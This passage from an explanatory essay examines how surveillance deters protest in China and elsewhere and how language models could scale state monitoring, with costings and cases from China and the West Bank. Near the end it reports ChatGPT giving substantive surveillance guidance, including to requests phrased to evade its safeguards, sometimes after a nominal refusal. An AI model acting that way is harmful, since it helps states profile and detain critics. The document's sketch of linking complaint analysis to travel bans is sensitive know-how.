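|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students in the hall (6.1 out of 10) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (5.2 out of 10) | −1.4 | No significant effect |
| Share of others expected to complain (43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to complain (2.3 on a scale from 1 to 4) | No significant effect | −0.28 |

Both kinds of surveillance made students expect far fewer others to join in. Xu finds that this expectation, more than any loss of trust, explains why students became less willing to complain. Surveillance may therefore stop a protest even among people who still trust one another, because each assumes the rest will stay home.

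The results for the students' own willingness are less certain because an appendix table that should contain these estimates has different numbers, which look more like the results for another question. The complaint was also online, which gives internet monitoring an advantage over informers. A street protest might have produced the opposite result.

The smaller loss of trust under digital surveillance is more convincing, though the scenario partly produced it, because students who had just read that neighbours were selling names naturally trusted their neighbours less. Real informers also sell names, so the comparison is still fair. If digital surveillance causes less resentment, a government can extend it further before people object, and more people may then censor themselves.

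Xu also uses a real event, the explosions that killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015. Censorship of Weibo increased about tenfold afterwards, while a national survey was under way. Internet users interviewed in the two weeks after the explosions were less likely than those interviewed in the two weeks before to think that the law protected public criticism of the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. The two groups did not clearly differ in their trust in other people.

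The explosions themselves could have made people more cynical about petitions. Xu finds larger effects in provinces with more of the camera pilots, which suggests that surveillance contributed. However, street cameras are an indirect measure of how closely a province watches the internet, and after the explosions people mostly saw posts being deleted.

### Learning what surveillance is for

A government that wants to frighten its opponents has to let them know it is watching, but this can reduce public support for the government. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed two separate samples of Chinese internet users (1,049 and 1,084 people) in spring 2023. All respondents read that surveillance helps catch criminals and control disease. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor everyone's daily activities, others read that the state uses it to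 suppress dissent, and a third group read both.

Among people who read both, average support fell for every kind of surveillance: by 4 percent for cameras in public places, 5.4 percent for cameras in residential areas, 11.6 percent for tracking phones and 12.6 percent for analysing what people do on them. Most people still accepted cameras in public places, for which average support was 3.35 on a four-point scale and fell by only about 0.13 points. Support for analysing phone use was already low, at about 2.2. The study measures disapproval, and people who disapprove of a system may still obey it.

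Support also fell in similar experiments in other countries, but by very different amounts. Karpa and Rochlitz (*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, 2024) find that awareness of possible misuse reduces support in democracies as well as autocracies. In their 2025 survey of 3,124 people in Kazakhstan, 78.1 percent approved of using algorithms in government. Mentioning political control reduced support by 5.9 percent, compared with 25 percent in a similar Russian survey in October 2022.

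### Can researchers believe the answers?

Fear affects surveys as well as protests, so it may distort studies that try to measure it. A list experiment can reduce this distortion. Some respondents say how many of three harmless statements they agree with, while others do the same for a list that adds a sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed a view on it.

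*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* uses list experiments to estimate support for the Communist Party at between 50 and 70 percent, compared with the usual 90 percent or more. The share of respondents who cite fear of repression as a reason for not protesting rises from 8 percent in direct questions to about 40 percent in the list experiments. This is some of the best evidence that deterrence is widespread in China, and it suggests that direct questions badly underestimate it. But *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they heard that a survey was affiliated with the Party.

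Fear probably makes the effects in Kazakhstan and in Chen and Zhan's study look smaller than they are. The most frightened Kazakhs may have ignored the survey or given a safe answer instead of declining to answer. Chinese respondents who had just read about repression had more reason to feign support. Chen and Zhan's results hold when they adjust for how often each person skipped sensitive questions, but the adjustment doesn't detect people who answered and lied.

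Another problem is that people may react differently to imaginary surveillance than to real surveillance. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, told 4,507 people in China about a fictional character living under digital surveillance and censorship. Reading about the repressive side of these controls reduced support much more when people imagined themselves in the character's place than when they judged the government's real policies. People may have hidden their views about the real policies or found reasons to accept conditions they have to live with. Either way, students' reactions to an imaginary residence hall are a poor guide to the size of the effect in real politics.

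Xu argues that students are the group most likely to protest, so anything that deters them should deter other people even more. The Kazakh study gives some reason to doubt this, since the people normally most willing to speak reacted most strongly to the reminder. Surveillance might have less effect on people who never intended to say anything.

### Why the threat needs renewing

If people censor themselves only while they believe the threat, the effect may not last. Another study by Chen and Zhan, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that compliance in Chinese pilot projects rose at first and then faded. They attribute the rise to people watching themselves and one another, and the decline partly to people reassessing the risk of disobeying.

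Suppose someone knows of ten acts of defiance, two of which the police punished, and so estimates the risk of punishment at 20 percent. This person values speaking out at 1 and being punished at -10, so staying silent makes sense as long as the estimated risk is above 10 percent. If the person then hears of 20 more acts that went unpunished, the estimate falls to 2/30, or about 7 percent, and the person speaks out. If the police then visibly punish two more acts, the estimate rises to 4/32, or 12.5 percent, and the person falls silent again.

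A ruler in this position has to punish a large enough share of the defiance that people hear about. This may require very few arrests, because frightened people seldom defy the government. Harsher punishment can also make up for rarer punishment. If its severity were 20 instead of 10, the person would stay silent at any risk above 5 percent, and the 20 unpunished acts would not have changed that. Russia's long sentences for a small number of protesters could work this way, whatever the courts' reasons for them. Surveillance would then have replaced many mild punishments with a few severe ones.

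The cameras' effect faded, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain compliance. This suggests that more monitoring can't fully replace punishment. If people had just stopped noticing the cameras, a reminder should have been enough. Research cited in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* also found that personal legal threats silenced people more than the existence of a law did.

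Publicising punishments has a drawback, though, because support falls when people learn that surveillance is used for repression. A government can partly avoid this by warning only the people it wants to silence, as police did when they phoned a protester in Beijing and made passengers in the Moscow metro sign promises. Such warnings keep the threat credible to likely protesters, while most of the public doesn't hear about them.

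## What automated analysis of text and records changes

A government that wants to warn only its likely opponents must first identify them. Much of the information it needs is in text, such as private messages, informers' reports and police notes, and security services have usually collected more of it than their staff could read. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, let them process much more of it. Israeli intelligence sources say that such software has increased arrests in the West Bank, but most of the evidence from China so far concerns proposals, purchases and pilot tests.

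### The Stasi's card index

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the informers at about one in 100 East Germans. The files fill 111 kilometres of shelves and have an index of 39 million cards, according to the NZ Herald. To learn whether two people had ever met, an officer had to find the right cards, fetch the files and read them.

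Watching even a minor suspect took several people. ProPublica's *How the Stasi Spied on Social Networks* describes a file on a man who wrote oppositional poetry. The Stasi assigned three informants to him but had not yet opened his mail or tapped his phone when the regime collapsed. If every suspect had needed three informants of their own, 189,000 informants could have covered only 63,000 people at a time.

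### How many people watch China

China has far fewer secret police relative to its population than East Germany had. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) estimates that the country's domestic security agency, the First Bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, has about 100,000 agents. To match the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, China would need 8.4 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the Stasi's staff included foreign spies and the First Bureau is not China's only secret police force.

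China has not cut back on informers in the same way. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people belong to the most common category of informer (*CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei*, China Leadership Monitor, 2024). That is 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, close to the East German share. Their work is mostly less political, though. Pei says that only about 3 percent of what they report concerns political enemies, while the rest describes what is going on in society (*Minxin Pei*, interview with Cheung, 2024). The police also run their own informers, whose number is secret.

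Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and party organisation, and that technology only strengthens it. Masks defeat some cameras and aluminium foil blocks a phone's signal, and Pei argues that only manpower and organisation can fill such gaps. Nobody can be sure which colleague is an informer. The Communist Party has cells in workplaces and villages that can recruit helpers, mostly without paying them. A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras would still lack the party's organisation.

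Close surveillance is also labour-intensive. Pei estimates that two police and party watchlists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Around sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch a single important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take between 36 and 64 million people, but China has about 2 million uniformed police. Pei therefore thinks the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump turned another 1 percent of the population into potential threats.

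These estimates are rough, since Pei pieced them together from local government yearbooks. Pei also says that outsiders know very little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are classified. That makes it hard to be confident that technology matters less than labour. The argument mostly describes Chinese surveillance before the police had language models, which take over work that cameras could not.

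### From a pile of reports to an answer

Much of China's written information comes from grid workers. Local governments divide towns into grids of roughly 1,000 people, and a worker patrols each grid and reports problems through a phone app. Pei calls combining these reports "really tough". *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020) found that human inefficiency, incomplete data and incompatible systems were holding back the government's plan for files that update themselves.

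Language models could help with several parts of this job. Suppose that a grid worker reports an argument over unpaid wages, a hotel registers a guest and the police record a phone call in Uyghur. Software can transcribe and translate the call, then match all three records to the same man, even if one misspells his name and another gives only his phone number. A language model can write a one-page summary of the records, and an officer can ask it whether the man has met anyone from a certain village. The software searches the files for relevant passages, and the model uses them to write an answer.

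Older software could search for a keyword, but an officer had to guess the word and read the results. A language model can also recognise a complaint that contains none of the expected words. But it can give a fluent answer that the records do not support, as Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs develops language models, warns in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. An officer who reads only the summary would not notice the mistake. Such mistakes add to the errors in predicting who will dissent.

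Models work less well in languages and dialects with little written text. The Israeli army found that existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects of Palestinians, so Unit 8200, its electronic intelligence unit, began training its own large model. One source says the model learned from about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Even a call with no intelligence value, such as one asking someone to come outside, is useful for training because it shows how people talk. Private calls may also contain opinions that people would never post in public, which would partly solve the shortage of honest data that Yang and Roberts describe.

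China has a similar problem with Uyghur and Tibetan. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that commercial Chinese models handle these languages too poorly for effective monitoring, and that companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models that can analyse minority-language text, audio and video, and is already testing some.

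No model can recover information that officials left out of their reports. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, explain that local officials may exaggerate or invent minor problems, such as poor restaurant hygiene, so they can claim to have solved them. The same officials may hide a mass protest to avoid punishment, so summaries of their reports can mislead Beijing as falsified statistics do.

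### The cost of reading a million reports

Suppose that a city's grid workers file a million short reports a year. At one minute per report, a person would need 16,667 hours to read them all. A model would have to process perhaps 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per report, including its instructions and its answer. The table assumes that labour costs $10 an hour and that the model costs $1 per million tokens. Model prices vary widely, and a police force that runs a free model on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity instead.

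| Way of reading a million reports | Hours of labour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People read each report for a minute | 16,667 | $166,667 |
| People skim 3,000 reports an hour | 333 | $3,333 |
| A model reads them | 0 | $600 |

The skimming speed comes from Deng and colleagues, who cite a 2013 visit to Weibo's censorship office. Each of its roughly 150 censors was supposed to review 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. At that speed, together they could review a million posts in a little over two hours, so people could already spot obviously forbidden posts fairly cheaply. The model's big advantage is in careful reading, where it costs less than 1 percent as much as a person and would still cost under 4 percent as much at ten times the price.

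Reading is only part of the work, however. Suppose that 20,000 of the reports look suspicious, that an officer spends ten minutes checking each one, and that pairs of officers then visit 5,000 people for two hours each. The checks take 3,333 hours and the visits take 20,000. The whole operation takes 40,000 hours and costs $400,000 with human readers, compared with 23,333 hours and about $234,000 with a model. The model cuts the cost of reading by more than 99 percent but the total cost by only about 42 percent, so the price of each successful targeting in the earlier formula falls much less than the price of reading.

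The hours saved would be enough for about 4,000 more visits, so the city could nearly double the number of people it visits without hiring anyone. If nobody read the reports before, the model saves no labour and instead creates 23,333 hours of new police work. Whether automated reading reduces the number of officers or increases the number of visits depends on how many reports went unread before, and secret police archives suggest that many usually did.

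Pei argues that high-tech surveillance does not save money, because cameras need constant cleaning and networks need upgrades. Chinese local governments, which pay about 85 percent of domestic security costs, are short of money. Pei's argument is weaker for language models, because they mostly process text the state already collects.

### Proposals, purchases and working systems

Many of the most alarming Chinese systems exist only as patents. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, describes several from the past two years. A law university in Chongqing proposed software that scores petitioners, the people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. The software would treat petitioners as high-risk if they had gone a year without steady work, stayed at home for a week or more, or posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month.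 Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's models to predict incidents from reports on people's personalities and emotional states. A patent from a state laboratory in Henan covers using language models to track "focus groups" such as migrant workers and parolees.

Patents show what institutions think officials might want, and universities may file them for reasons that have little to do with the police. The China Media Project says it is unclear whether all these systems will be fully deployed.

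Purchase records are slightly better evidence. In 2023, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered an AI platform to monitor gatherings and raise an alarm, according to Ryan and colleagues. The Chinese company Baidu won the contract. The order did not specify which gatherings should trigger an alarm, and the same platform was also supposed to find illegally parked cars.

In 2025 many Chinese police forces announced that they had adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hangzhou added one to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan county said that theirs could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and conclude that generative AI is still at an early stage in these systems. The announcements are evidence that the police want to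 look modern and probably that they have installed the software, but not that it has led to any arrests.

Automation has gone further in censorship. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship, and that large technology companies sell their censorship tools to smaller ones. But people still handle posts that require political or cultural judgement, and more than 100 job advertisements show that companies keep hiring censors.

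OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records. Another user wanted promotional material for a tool that would search foreign social media for political and religious content. Neither used ChatGPT for monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government body had used either tool.

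The most detailed account comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes internal reports that a single user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports said that 300 people in one province worked on operations to influence opinion and silence critics, and described using AI to monitor and profile targets and to translate. Teams in the province had reportedly experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of the operations but could not confirm the claims about the models. If the reports are accurate, AI was helping a large staff rather than replacing it.

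The clearest case of such systems in use is in the West Bank. +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that the Israeli army was already using smaller language models to transcribe and translate Palestinians' conversations and to find people who expressed anger at the occupation. One source said the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones during raids. A larger model was still in training in late 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had started to use it.

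### Are more people under close watch?

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the smaller models, together with mass surveillance, had significantly increased arrests in the West Bank. Commanders who do not know Arabic can now read intercepted conversations in Hebrew and choose suspects from growing lists. One source said a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. Several said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, in which the army holds someone without charge or trial for six months at a time.

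This is the best direct evidence that automated reading increases repression. If a commander wants 100 arrests and needs only a vague suspicion for each, software that finds angry remarks in millions of conversations will always supply enough names. More accurate translation would not reduce the number of arrests. The sources said the scale of arrests in the West Bank was a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy.

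However, the sources are anonymous and give no figures. Even without the software, the army would probably have arrested many more people in the West Bank after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Unit 8200 was also monitoring political activists and other civilians with no militant connections more than a decade ago, so its interest in such people predates the models. The army did not answer specific questions. It said that professionals oversee its use of technology to make the information as accurate as possible, which doesn't address how many people it arrests.

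A better test would compare arrests in areas whose commanders received the translated material early with arrests in areas whose commanders received it later. Nobody outside the army seems to have the data to do this.

It is still a forecast, though a plausible one, that language models will put more people in China under close watch. The limit Pei describes comes partly from desk work, and software could read every report about 25 million people instead of 12 million with more computing power but few extra staff. It could not supply the five-person teams, so the extra people would probably be more likely to have their records read closely than to be physically watched.

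### Officials who could refuse

A ruler who needs thousands of people to read private messages depends on their cooperation. Some may ignore a harmless joke, warn a friend or tell a journalist about the work. In Xinjiang, for example, overworked officers entered convenient answers in an app. If software does the reading, fewer people can do any of this.

Suppose that each person who reads files on peaceful critics has a 1 percent chance of exposing the operation. The chance that at least one reader does so is 63 percent with 100 readers (1 − 0.99^100) and 5 percent with five. This assumes that the readers decide independently, but one refusal might encourage others, and a ruler who needs only five people can choose the most loyal.

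The West Bank offers a small piece of evidence for this. Commanders there used to depend on Unit 8200's language centres for Arabic material and can now do without them. Years ago, former soldiers from the unit revealed that it had collected information on Palestinians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation for use in blackmail. An army with fewer human listeners will have fewer such witnesses. But nobody has shown that the language centres ever refused a commander's request, so the claim that bypassing them removes a real restraint is still a prediction.

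The need for human staff may never have restrained surveillance much. The Stasi depended on about 280,000 employees and informers, and it still grew every year. A desk officer who refuses to read letters is also fairly easy to replace. Soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd matters more, and software that reads text does not change that.

AI companies could in principle take over some of this role by refusing to help, but so far they have not been much of an obstacle. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, but the army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service and began building its own model. ChatGPT also refused to help the Chinese law enforcement user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly that campaign.

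ChatGPT does not always refuse surveillance requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* reports that in spring 2026 the chatbot gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, and to 40 of 55 others phrased to get around its safeguards. Some answers contained a refusal followed by detailed instructions. The requests were not a representative sample, so these figures do not show how often ChatGPT would help a real police force. Refusals by commercial chatbots are more likely to hinder a small police department than the Chinese state, because a large security service has its own engineers and can download a model that no company can switch off.

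### Police still have to act on a flag

The best-supported finding is that governments still need people to act on what the software finds. In November 2017, more than 2,000 private teachers from over 20 provinces petitioned the Ministry of Education in Beijing. One of them said the authorities had intercepted many others after monitoring their WeChat messages. Deng and colleagues conclude that surveillance may have made the protest smaller but did not prevent it.

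Staffing and the need for central approval also slowed the response to the protests of November 2022. Pei points out that they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. A language model might have flagged the first angry posts within seconds, but it could not have made the political decision or brought off-duty staff back to work. Police recruitment fell slightly in Chinese cities that bought facial recognition, but those cities still needed officers to knock on doors.

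A government can enforce some punishments without officers. By the end of 2018, China's court blacklists had blocked 17.46 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.47 million attempts to buy high-speed train tickets. Most of these cases probably involved unpaid debts, but the same kind of ban also affected Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had exposed corruption. A government could restrict critics' travel by connecting a model that analyzes complaints to a ticketing system that enforces bans. Both parts already exist, although nobody has documented a government using them together against dissidents.
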